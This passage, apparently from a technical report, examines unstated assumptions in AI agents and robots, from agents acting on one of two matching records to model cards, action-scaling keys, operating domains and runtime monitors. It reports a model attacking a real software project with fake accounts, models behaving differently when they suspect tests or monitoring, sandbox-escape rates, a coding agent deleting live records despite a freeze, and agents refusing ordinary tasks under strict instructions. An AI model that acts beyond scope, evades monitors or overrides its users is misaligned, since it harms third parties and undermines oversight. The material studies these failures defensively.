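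### Worlds that look the same

More careful reasoning cannot solve the problem of a search that hides the second record. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same instruction, one with a single matching reservation and one with two. Suppose that every lookup the agent may use returns the same results in both worlds, or random results with the same distribution. At the start the agent has seen only its instructions, so it chooses each possible first step equally often in both worlds. If that step is a lookup, the results have the same distribution too, and so do the agent's choices after reading them. The argument repeats for every later lookup. If α is the probability that the agent acts before asking its first question, then

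α(one record) = α(two records).

When the worlds differ slightly, the agent's probability of acting can differ between them by at most ε, the total variation distance between its transcripts in the two worlds. That distance is the largest difference between the worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts. If ε is 0.05, an agent that acts in 98% of cases with one record must act in at least 93% of cases with two.

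The result holds for any model and any prompt, and for added checks that use the same lookups, such as a second model that reviews each action. Such a check lowers α equally in both worlds, so it blocks correct cancellations at the same rate as wrong ones. To do better, the agent has to ask a question or get a lookup it didn't have before.

### Counting a record and listing it

To measure what agents do, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates across 14 domains. Each template gives the agent a one-sentence description of its role, a request, a search tool, a tool for opening records, and a tool that makes one irreversible change. The researchers varied the number of matching records and what the search returned. They ran each template five times for each combination of agent and condition, for a total of 80 runs per combination. An agent that makes the change while two records match has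 broken the rule, because these tasks end before the user can answer a question.

The study covered 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, the newest Claude and GPT models available in October 2026. The table shows the percentage of runs in which they made the change.

| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
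| The only match | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two matches, no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(One of the earlier agents did not run the version with the note.)

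The earlier agents acted in 54% of runs after seeing a count of the matching records and in 20% after seeing a full list, although either is enough to show that more than one record fits. Some of these agents often hesitate even when only one record matches, which lowers both figures. Among the 18 agents that act reliably on a single match, the rates were 65% and 24%.

The newest models never acted after either result, but they nearly always acted when the search gave no sign of a second record. The tool's description was like that of the full-list tool, so a model that relied on the description had no reason to look further. The note made these models cautious even when there was only one match. They acted in 4% to 13% of those runs, almost the same as with two matches. The bound predicts this, because the note appears in both cases.

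Most earlier agents could report the count when asked. Qwen3 32B correctly answered that there were two matches in 91% of separate trials, but it still made the change in 94% of runs. Whether the agent opens the other record seems to matter more. The 36 agents made the change in 8% of runs when they opened that record first, compared with 74% when they didn't. Agents chose whether to look, so part of this difference may reflect more cautious agents looking more often. But a similar pattern appeared when gpt-oss-120b ran with different amounts of reasoning. From low to high effort, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and its rate of acting on two matches fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs with one match.

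The researchers also added an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) telling agents to act only within what the user's words authorise and to ask if several records fit. This reduced how often agents acted after a count from 54% to 9%, but only seven of the 36 agents applied the instruction selectively. Another 16 became so cautious that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match. Unnecessary questions are also a failure, so some benchmarks of declining to act pair tasks an agent should refuse with tasks it should complete. When the search returned an unmarked first match, each agent's rate of acting under this instruction differed by less than 9 percentage points between cases with one matching record and cases with two.

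Listing both matches protected users much less when the request began with an easier task. If a user asked to cancel Daniel Okafor's reservation and then Sophia Silva's, and only Silva's name matched two records, the earlier agents acted on the ambiguous part in 65% of runs, compared with 20% without the easier task. In 87% of those runs, they changed both matching records. A developer who tests only one task per request would miss this.

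### When the user's claim is false

A second set of 16 templates tested claims such as "It is empty". In each, the user asked for an action on a record and gave a reason that was either true or false. For example, the user might ask the agent to revoke an access key because no service uses it, when one service does. The averages below cover the 27 earlier agents that acted in at least 80% of runs when the claim was true.

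| | Claim true, or would be | Contradicted by a count | Contradicted by a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states the claim | 95% | 28% | 29% |
| User says nothing about it | 83% | 67% | 69% |

A count now worked as well as a list. Stating the claim also made agents better at distinguishing an empty folder from one that wasn't. With a count, the gap between how often they acted in the two cases grew from 17 to 67 points. Agents also opened the contradicting item in 42% of runs, up from 13%. The newest models never acted on a false claim.

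A user who asks an agent to delete a folder without calling it empty may well want its contents deleted too, so the bottom row does not show a violation of the rule. An agent that passes this test can therefore still delete files the user has forgotten.

False reassurance about a different record had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues added "There is only one" to the reservation requests, the 18 reliable agents acted despite a count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. GLM-4.7 opened the second record in 79% of runs without the sentence and in 5% with it, and its rate of acting rose from 9% to 95%. The researchers suggest that earlier agents check what users say about the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless those records are in view. Other explanations are possible, because the two sets of tasks also differ in wording and domain, and a second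 matching record means only that the action might be wrong, whereas a file in an "empty" folder definitely contradicts the user. Across all 31 agents that ran both sets, the increase was about 7 percentage points, which is within the noise.

### Actions that can be undone

An undo tool makes disclosure possible, but an agent that has one may still act without telling anybody. The tool is of little use to users who don't know that anything is in doubt. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a reversible version of the change, along with a tool to restore the record. Agents that had held back from the irreversible version acted more often, and for four of them the rate of acting on two-part requests rose by 21 to 44 points. Yet of the 12 agents that acted after a count of two, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

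Disclosure can also come too late. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible change, it mentioned the other match afterward. It would be safer for the software to send the user a notice listing the other matches and hold the change until a deadline passes, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the model.

### Two customers with the same name

Tests with small invented databases may exaggerate the problem, so the retail experiment mentioned earlier is a useful comparison. For that experiment, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, an established benchmark in which agents serve a shop's simulated customers. The benchmark's customer lookup returns the first customer with a given name and zip code, and no two of the 500 original customers share both.

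The assumption that no two customers match becomes less safe as a business grows, because n customers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could match. A shop with 500 customers has 124,750 pairs, and one with 50,000 has about 1.25 billion. If one pair in ten million shares a name and zip code, the smaller shop will probably have no such pair, while the larger one can expect about 125.

The researchers added the second customer to each of 87 tasks, with a different street, other orders and other payment methods. Thirteen earlier agents handled each task once, for 1,131 conversations in total, and another language model played the customer. When the lookup returned the added customer first, the agents made the wrong-account changes mentioned earlier, which include using the other customer's payment method, in 23% of conversations. In most of these cases, the agent never questioned the account. The agents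 also revealed some of the other customer's data in 93% of conversations and completed 10% of tasks, down from 65%. When the lookup returned the added customer second, they made no wrong-account changes.

Newer models also had this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations, even though both had always opened a second record when the count in a search result included it.

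Changing the lookup helped much more. The next table gives percentages for a simulated customer who knows their own street address. Where the order of the two customers matters, the percentages are averaged over both orders.

| Lookup | Wrong-account changes | Other customer's data revealed | Other customer's street named | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
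| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with partly hidden addresses | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |
| No second customer | – | – | – | 66.0 |

Returning every match let agents compare the accounts, but they often opened both to do this and then revealed details of the wrong one. Hiding the house numbers mostly prevented this. But agents then asked the customer to choose between, say, an address on Park Avenue and one on Elm Street, which revealed the other person's street.

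With the street check, the tool reports that two customers match and requests a street address. It returns an account only if the address matches exactly one. This design guarantees the zeros when the customer is truthful. The more informative result is that agents still completed as many tasks as they did with no second customer. The researchers did not test customers who lie about their street or don't know it. They also did not compare the check with giving agents the full list and telling them to ask for the street, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from withholding the accounts.

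Stricter instructions were a poor substitute. In one variant, the lookup returned a warning that other customers might match, and the shop's policy required agents to treat the customer's identity as unresolved until the customer gave a unique identifier, such as an email address. The simulated customers had no email address. In conversations with no second customer, the two newest models completed two of 80 tasks, down from 67.

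The experiment does not measure how often deployed lookups hide duplicates, so the researchers had a language model read the code of 418 lookup tools from benchmarks, agent toolkits and servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Outside the benchmarks, 211 tools limited how many results they returned, and 85 of those gave no sign that more might exist. In 73 of the 85, the underlying service reported that there might be more results, but the tool dropped that information. However, 79 of the 85 returned at least ten results, enough to list two customers with the same name. Only four tools in the survey clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, and three of those were in benchmarks. The researchers chose the servers and toolkits by hand, so these counts are not estimates for agent tools in general.

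### People without authority

An agent can find the right account without knowing whether the user is allowed to change it. Anyone who knows Sophia Silva's name, zip code and street would pass the street check, so a real shop also needs a login. Zhao and colleagues did not test claims of ownership or authority, and there is less evidence on how agents handle these claims than on how they handle duplicate records.

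Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority but cannot distinguish whose requests it should serve. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, includes an audit of four related open-source runtimes, the programs that connect a language model to chat channels and tools. Each runtime uses the sender's identity only to decide whether to let a message through, so the model receives no information about who sent it or what that person may do. If a shop's manager and a temporary worker can both message the agent, it cannot distinguish a refund the manager ordered from one the worker had no right to order.

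The bound for indistinguishable worlds applies here too. An agent that receives identical text from an authorised and an unauthorised sender must comply with the same probability α in both cases. Over two independent runs, it serves the authorised sender and refuses the unauthorised one with probability α(1 − α), which is at most 25%. In *SudoBench*, the joint pass rate was 5.8% when models lacked authorisation information and 49% when they had it. With the information, models refused most unauthorised requests, but 49% is still far too low for an agent that can issue refunds.

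Users can also claim an identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) notes that a model told "I am your developer" may correctly answer that it can't verify this. When the study then asked four hosted assistants to devise a way of verifying the claim, their behaviour diverged sharply. Questioning the user can't verify it, because the answers are only more text from the same person. Conventional systems rely on login sessions or cryptographic credentials from outside the conversation. The study shows that a conversation can change how a model treats the user, but not that anybody got past real access controls this way.

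An agent may also do more than a legitimate user authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) examines whether agents stay within the scope of a user's instructions when there is no attacker and no outside restriction. A developer should record the assumption that the user is legitimate separately from the assumption that the user authorised the agent's actions, since a login can establish who the user is but not how much they meant to permit.

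### Whether the situation is a test

An agent may also assume that its surroundings are simulated, or that they are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that began with a false assumption of this kind. An evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

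In a related incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

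The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", partly because it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent after finding an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the project. But a human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. In the terms of the look-or-ask rule, the model treated a claim as settled when the evidence left it open.

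Later experiments make it doubtful that the false belief caused the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) returned the model to the moment before it submitted the code, this time with simulated tools. The researchers edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The robot policies that represented the requested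 object internally but fetched another one similarly failed to act on information they had.

Newer models can be harder to test because they may suspect that they are being tested. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these experiments, but its reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test of its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

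cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites figures from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

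A simple calculation shows why the direction and size matter. Let t be the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a test, and let b₁ and b₀ be its rates of harmful behaviour with and without that belief. The overall rate is

t × b₁ + (1 − t) × b₀.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If it suspects one in only 10% of runs in operation, the rate there will be 18%. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may be more reckless than it would be in operation. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because some models say this in real use too.

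The bound that limits an agent with a poor lookup is also useful to testers. If a model can observe no difference between the test and the real task, it must act equally often in both until it asks its first question. If the distributions of what it observes are within a total variation distance of 0.05, its rates of acting can differ by at most five percentage points. Testers can therefore make evaluations more informative by making them harder to distinguish from real use. They can also vary how strongly a model suspects a test, by adding or removing clues, and measure how its behaviour changes.

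AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that AISI also found models sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. In one AISI test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of its runs. When it tried in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time. If it also refused 64% of the time in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs there. That figure would rise to 45% if the model did not suspect a test, assuming that suspicion was its only reason for refusing and that the additional attempts succeeded equally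 often.

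## Model cards and other records of operating conditions

Developers who discover an assumption through an audit, a test or an accident still have to tell the people who will deploy and use the system. A line in the software specification about the false touchdown signal might have saved the Mars Polar Lander. But a document can't record an assumption nobody has noticed, and it can't make a condition hold or stop a system when the condition fails.

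### The model card

The best-known format is the model card, a short standard document that states a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They included example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

The "factors" section, one of nine on the card, comes close to what a robot's users need. Developers use it to report how performance varies with the people involved, the instruments that capture the input, and the environment. Mitchell and colleagues note that face detection can depend on the camera's lens and may get worse in low light or humid air. Robot developers could use the same section to report how performance varies with camera height, lighting and wear on the gripper pads.

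Many developers leave out this information. Researchers who surveyed Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found that more than half of the models had no card. In the existing cards, developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

Cards also lack a common structure. One project found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them, so a program could not easily look up the supported camera positions in a given card. The project also had language models score the documentation of 50 models for completeness, for less than $3 in total. Safety evaluations and critical risks made up 45% of the score, so a robot's card could score well without giving the camera's height.

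### The Gemini Robotics cards

*Gemini Robotics* (Abeyruwan, Ainslie et al., 2025) includes a card for Google DeepMind's robot models. The card's "Model Usage & Limitations" section has a single row, on ethics and risks, which refers readers to other documents. The "Hardware" row lists the chips Google used for training. The card does not give a camera position, gripper type, maximum load or control rate. For test results, it refers readers to the main text of the paper, which describes tests with new lighting, a new background and extra objects.

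The paper contains a good list of operating conditions, but it is in a prompt for a language model. In one experiment, a Gemini model controlled a two-armed robot by writing code, so the researchers had to describe the robot's surroundings. The prompt gives the table's size (80 by 40 cm), the length of the gripper's fingers (9 cm), how far they open (6.5 cm) and which part of the table each arm can reach. It also gives a test for contact, which is whether the distance between the fingers is greater than zero after the gripper closes. In one published run the distance was 0.0, and the model treated the grasp as a failure and tried again.

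Even this test depends on an unstated convention, the unit of distance. One of the published runs gives the distance in centimetres and another in metres. "Greater than zero" works in both units, but if a developer raised the limit to 0.5 to allow for sensor noise, the test would require half a centimetre in one run and half a metre in the other.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, is more informative. It says the model is intended as a base for tasks on two-armed robots. Google DeepMind tested the model mainly on standing robots, so the card puts the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control out of scope. It also recommends separate controllers for collisions, balance and force. On two robots introduced late in training, the model succeeded 53.3% and 75.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous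 version. A buyer can infer that the model needs training on a new robot and may still fail often.

The card omits where the cameras should be, how much light the model needs, how heavy an object can be, and how often the robot should receive commands. It describes the output only as "Robot actions as numerical values", without units. It states that the model has limited ability to generalise to tasks outside its training distribution, but a reader can't tell which tasks those are because the card describes the training data only as images, text, and robot sensor and action data. Only selected testers can use the model, and they may receive more detail privately.

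Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a companion model that interprets scenes and outputs text. For that model's known limitations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general-purpose model on which the companion is built. Robot models change quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced another vision-language-action model less than four months after the July cards, and the new model may rely on different conditions.

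### Same weights, different movements

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, shows how a robot can fail just because its documentation omits the units of its actions, even when the team has exactly the right network.

A robot's action usually consists of several numbers, for example three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Their natural ranges differ, so developers rescale most of them before training. In the scheme Tai analyses, 0 stands for the 1st percentile of the values in the demonstrations and 1 for the 99th. The policy learns to output a rescaled value z, and separate software converts it back, a step called action unnormalization:

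command = q₀₁ + z × (q₉₉ − q₀₁),

where q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles. They are stored outside the network's weights, and a setting called a key selects the right pair for a dataset. If someone copies the key from a related dataset, the network's outputs stay the same but the robot receives different commands. The new commands still look plausible, so nothing need produce an error message.

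Writing c for the correct key and w for the wrong one, and subtracting one command from the other, gives the displacement:

shift = (q₀₁ʷ − q₀₁ᶜ) + z × [(q₉₉ʷ − q₀₁ʷ) − (q₉₉ᶜ − q₀₁ᶜ)].

Suppose the correct range is −0.5 to 0.5, the wrong range is −0.8 to 0.8, and z is 0.9. The correct command is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.40, but the robot receives −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 0.64. The difference matches the formula, which gives −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.24. When z is 0.5, both commands are zero, and when z is 0.1, the difference is −0.24. This wrong key makes every command 60% larger in either direction, which a quick trial with small movements might not reveal.

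The scale of z is also a convention. In some software z runs from −1 to 1, so an output of 0.9 gives commands of 0.45 and 0.72, a shift of 0.27. A complete record has to include both the scale and the percentiles.

Because the shift depends only on z and the two sets of percentiles, a program can calculate it without running the network or moving a robot. Tai's pre-rollout certificate does this in five steps:

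1. Rescale a sample of recorded actions with the intended percentiles.
2. Convert them back twice, once with the intended percentiles and once with those in the deployed software.
3. Measure the distance between the two versions of each action.
4. Report the average distance, the largest percentiles and the share of actions above chosen limits.
5. Report which parts of the action changed most, whether the gripper command changed, and whether the two records rescale the same parts.

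Tai replaced the statistics of the LIBERO benchmark's Goal suite with those of its Long suite. The sampled actions moved by an average distance of 0.199, and 43.5% of them moved by more than 0.20.

### Replaying the demonstrations

To test whether such shifts affect the outcome, Tai replayed 30 recorded demonstrations from each suite in the simulator, starting from their original states. With the correct key, 28 Goal and 26 Spatial demonstrations succeeded, and Tai used only those. With the Long suite's key, 2 of the 28 Goal demonstrations and none of the 26 Spatial ones succeeded. Moving the percentiles a quarter of the way towards the wrong values reduced the successes to 17 on Goal and 9 on Spatial. The substitutions left the gripper commands unchanged, so the failures can't be due to the gripper opening when it should have closed.

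The size of the shift did not reliably predict the damage. One wrong key for the Goal suite had an average shift of 0.152 and left eight successes. Another had a smaller average shift, 0.132, but left only five. Just 0.3% of the second key's sampled shifts exceeded 0.20, which Tai warns is a reporting scale and not a safety limit. A team that treated 0.20 as a safety limit could approve that key, even though it ruined 23 of 28 runs.

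The certificate already requires the intended statistics, so a stricter check is possible. A program can compare hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) and refuse to start the robot if they differ. The certificate would then show whether the mismatch was a harmless formatting difference, with a shift of zero, or a real change in the commands.

Replay is limited evidence about real policies because it sends a fixed series of commands. A policy in operation receives new images, so it might correct an overshoot, or it might reach states unlike its training data and do worse. The tests, which used a simulator and at most 28 demonstrations per suite, show that the choice of key alone can turn a successful series of outputs into a failed one. They don't measure how often developers select the wrong key.

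Tai recommends that developers record a hash of the weights, the key and a hash of its statistics. The record should also state the gripper convention, whether actions are absolute or relative, the control frequency and how long the robot holds each action. If the policy outputs chunks of actions, the record should include how much of each chunk the robot executes. This last entry would have mattered for Yu's block-stacking policy, whose control program was left out of the planned release.

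Other conventions can also change unnoticed. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a common standard for connecting policies to simulators and robots, lists camera names, the order of colour channels and the scaling of gripper values. If a policy trained on red-green-blue images receives blue-green-red ones, red objects appear blue in its input, but the program still runs.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles state more systematically where a system should work. They specify its operational design domain (ODD), a term used by SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the set of conditions engineers designed the system for, such as types of road, places, weather, times of day and traffic. If a car at SAE's Level 4 leaves its ODD, it must bring itself to a safe state without human help.

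The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) gives developers a shared vocabulary for these conditions. It groups them into scenery (such as junctions and road works), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). A similar list for robot arms would prompt developers to give a camera position or state that they had not tested any.

In the notation used earlier, a declared domain D is sound if it lies inside E(policy, τ), the set of environments in which the policy is good enough. The system also has to detect when it is about to leave D. Excluding construction zones from the domain would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, because the cars would have had to recognise the zones to avoid them. Waymo's interim remedy of keeping the cars off freeways altogether is easier to enforce, because a car can look up the road type on a map.

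Lists of ranges can also mislead readers into thinking that every combination within the ranges is safe. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of runs under normal conditions, and each condition at the edge of its range multiplies success by 0.98. With one condition at its edge, success is 96%, which is above a 95% threshold. With two it is 94%, and with six it is 87%. Success can fall further than this multiplication predicts, as it did for the pairs of changes that Fei and colleagues tested. A record should therefore state which combinations the developers tried.

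### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) makes some documentation compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that include:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
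- specifications for the input data, where appropriate;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the computing and hardware resources the system needs, its expected lifetime, and its maintenance.

Deployers must use the system according to these instructions. Providers must also prepare more detailed technical documentation for the authorities.

The phrase "known or foreseeable" covers more than what the developer tested, but not a dependence that nobody could have anticipated. A robot's provider might find it hard to argue that a moved camera was unforeseeable, because so many published experiments have tested moved cameras. The Act does not prescribe a list of conditions like the one in ISO 34503, so two providers could give very different amounts of detail.

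These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A shop's customer-service agent will probably fall into neither group, but its developers could still use Article 13 as a template.

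### Rules that a program can read

Model cards and instructions for use are written for people. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a structured file that a deployed agent and the software around it can read to determine what the agent may do. Each rule has a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. It can also name the evidence that the system must log. For the shop, a rule might allow the agent to change an account's address if the account belongs to the logged-in customer. The log would then contain the session, the logged-in customer's account number and the number of the account to be changed.

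The file has ten sections, which also cover the deployment's scope, monitoring, performance limits and procedures for changing the rules. It has an owner and a version number, and can have start and end dates. Any exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. Another section links the rules to outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act's provisions on technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Two agents built on the same model will behave differently under different cards, so Mavračić treats the card as part of the deployed agent. Tai makes the same argument about a robot's action statistics.

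A validator checks each card before use. It rejects a card with a missing section or an end date before its start date, and it checks that the evidence named in the rules matches the data the monitoring section collects. The schema defines a condition as a string of text, and none of the checks Mavračić lists tests whether a program can evaluate it, so a rule with the condition "the customer seems genuine" could pass. Somebody still has to write the code that decides whether a condition is true.

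### Two sample entries

The assumption register from an audit is a good source for these records, but outsiders need more detail than a line in a working list gives. The examples below use invented figures and cover the bottle-moving arm and the shop's agent.

| Field | Grasping policy | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The gripper holds the bottle before the arm carries it | The account being changed belongs to the logged-in customer |
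| Evidence | 60 deliberately empty closures, 20 of them pressed against the basket; the check caught all 60 | 300 test conversations with a second customer of the same name and zip code; no wrong-account changes |
| Tested range | Dry plastic bottles, 200–600 g, 6–8 cm wide | Web chat, one customer per account; no phone calls, shared accounts or staff acting for customers |
| How to check it | Lift 1 cm; the load must rise by at least 1.5 newtons and the fingers must be at least 5 cm apart | Before saving, compare the account number in the login session with the one in the change |
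| If it fails | Lower the arm, open the gripper and retry once; then stop and call the operator | Block the change, reveal no account details and hand over to staff |
| Owner | Grasping engineer | Manager of the login system |
| Expiry event | New weights, gripper pads, force sensor or type of bottle | New login method, chat channel, lookup tool or agent permissions |

The evidence for the arm comes from deliberate misses because ordinary runs contain few misses. If one closure in ten misses, 200 normal attempts would include only about 20 misses. Even if the check caught all 20, it could still overlook up to 14% of misses, at 95% confidence. Catching all 60 deliberate misses lowers that bound to about 5%, but the bound for closures against the basket alone is still 14%.

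The operator can also use the tested weight range to see when the check will be wrong. A load of 1.5 newtons is the weight of about 150 grams, so the check would reject a lighter bottle even if the gripper held it firmly. The arm would put the bottle down, retry and call the operator. Without the range, the operator might waste time looking for a fault in the gripper.

In the shop's entry, the check confirms that two account numbers match, so a thief with the customer's password would pass it. The assumption that the logged-in person is the customer needs its own entry, probably with the same owner. The 300 conversations put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of wrong-account changes, but only for customers like those in the test.

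Expiry works better when a program can detect the event. *RoboLineage* (2026), an open-source system for managing robot data, keeps some of the records this would require. Its robot profile identifies the sources of camera images, robot state and actions, and their coordinate frames and timing. Before each training run, the system freezes the list of recordings in a "dataset lock", and afterwards it links the resulting weights to that lock. If the arm's entry also contained a hash of the weights, a program could mark the entry as expired as soon as someone installed new ones.

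*RoboLineage* also keeps rejected recordings and the reasons for rejecting them. That would help an auditor who finds 100 successful grasps in a row check whether somebody deleted the failures. The records can still contain mistakes. In a test on 500 recorded runs, the system's automated review admitted about four of the 194 runs that experts had rejected (2.1%) to the main training set.

### When nobody reads the document

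A common objection to these records is that people don't read them. A technician who moves a camera to clean a shelf is unlikely to consult a model card first. Providing the information doesn't guarantee compliance either. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted live records despite an explicit code freeze.

Machine-readable entries partly answer the objection, because a program can act on them even if nobody has read them. At startup, the arm could photograph a marker on the table and stop if the marker appears more than a centimetre from its recorded position. A technician who had violated the camera assumption would then find out about it before the arm moved. For agents, similar programs can enforce an entry just before each action.

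*XPolicyLab* provides some evidence that this is practical. It specifies its integration procedure precisely enough to be "executed rather than read". Automated checks first examine a policy's configuration and scripts, then run the policy against a mock environment to check the structure of its actions and whether it resets properly. The policy connects to a simulator or robot only after these checks. For one representative policy, following the standard cut integration time from over five hours to two, and giving the instructions to a coding agent cut it to 30 minutes. These figures don't show whether the checks prevent failures, but people are more likely to keep using checks that save them time.

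Some conditions can't be checked automatically. A camera may not show that a bottle is oily, and no field in a login session records that a customer misunderstood the question. The entry for such a condition can only list what people should watch for, so it should be short and reach those who could notice the problem, such as the person who handles the bottles.

Expiry can also create more work than a team can do. If 40 entries expire with every update to the weights and each takes an hour to retest, weekly updates would occupy one engineer full-time. The team would be tempted to renew entries without testing them, which would put false evidence in the register. Teams can reduce the load by automating tests in simulation and using the physical robot only for conditions whose failure would do lasting harm.

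Automated checks also come too late for some decisions. If a bottling plant is choosing between two robot arms, and the maker of one never tested it on wet bottles, the plant needs to know that before it buys.

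## Runtime monitors for robots

A startup check can confirm that the camera is in the right place, but not that it will stay there. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks conditions while the robot operates and can warn, block or stop the robot. Some monitors check a list of named assumptions, such as "the camera image is up to date". Others learn what failure or normal behaviour looks like, and raise an alarm without identifying which condition failed.

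### Tracking named assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, describes a method in which a robot's designers list what its software relies on and write a small function to check each item. In the main example, three programs control a simulated robot that has to drive through a maze to its charger within a time limit, guided by an overhead camera.

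| Program | What it relies on | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Current images with little noise or distortion and correct colours; a camera in its expected position, pointing down; a blue robot, a red charger and nothing else in those colours; robot, charger and obstacles all visible; no white obstacles | A consistent, accurate map |
| Planner | A correct map; a robot of the assumed size and shape; no other moving objects; a path that the search can find within 1,500 iterations; open ground that is equally easy to cross everywhere | A path of consistent length |
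| Controller | A feasible path; wheels that respond; the expected turning and driving speeds; no drift when driving straight | The expected movements |

The functions that check these items are called alignment checkers. The designers didn't write one for the camera's position because doing so was too difficult. This gap is unfortunate because a moved camera is one of the changes that learned policies handle worst.

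Two progress checkers measure the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. They don't correspond to any one assumption, but they can reveal a problem even if nobody listed its cause.

Checkers sometimes give a wrong reading for a moment, so the monitor smooths the alignment values:

new value = 0.3 × previous value + 0.7 × current reading.

If 1 means an assumption holds, a single false reading of 0 lowers the value from 1 to 0.3, and the next two correct readings raise it to 0.79 and 0.94. A lasting violation lowers the value to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.03, so the monitor reacts to a real change almost at once.

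### From violations to a predicted finishing time

The monitor also estimates whether the robot will still reach the charger in time, which a list of violations doesn't show. It starts from the planner's forecast of the time remaining if nothing goes wrong. This forecast allows four seconds per straight segment for turning, plus 1.2 times the driving time at full speed. For a path with three segments and 15 seconds of driving at full speed, the forecast is 4 × 3 + 1.2 × 15 = 30 seconds.

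The monitor then multiplies this forecast by a scaling factor learned from past runs. Each recorded moment in a past run supplies one example:

scaling = (actual finishing time − time elapsed) / planned time remaining.

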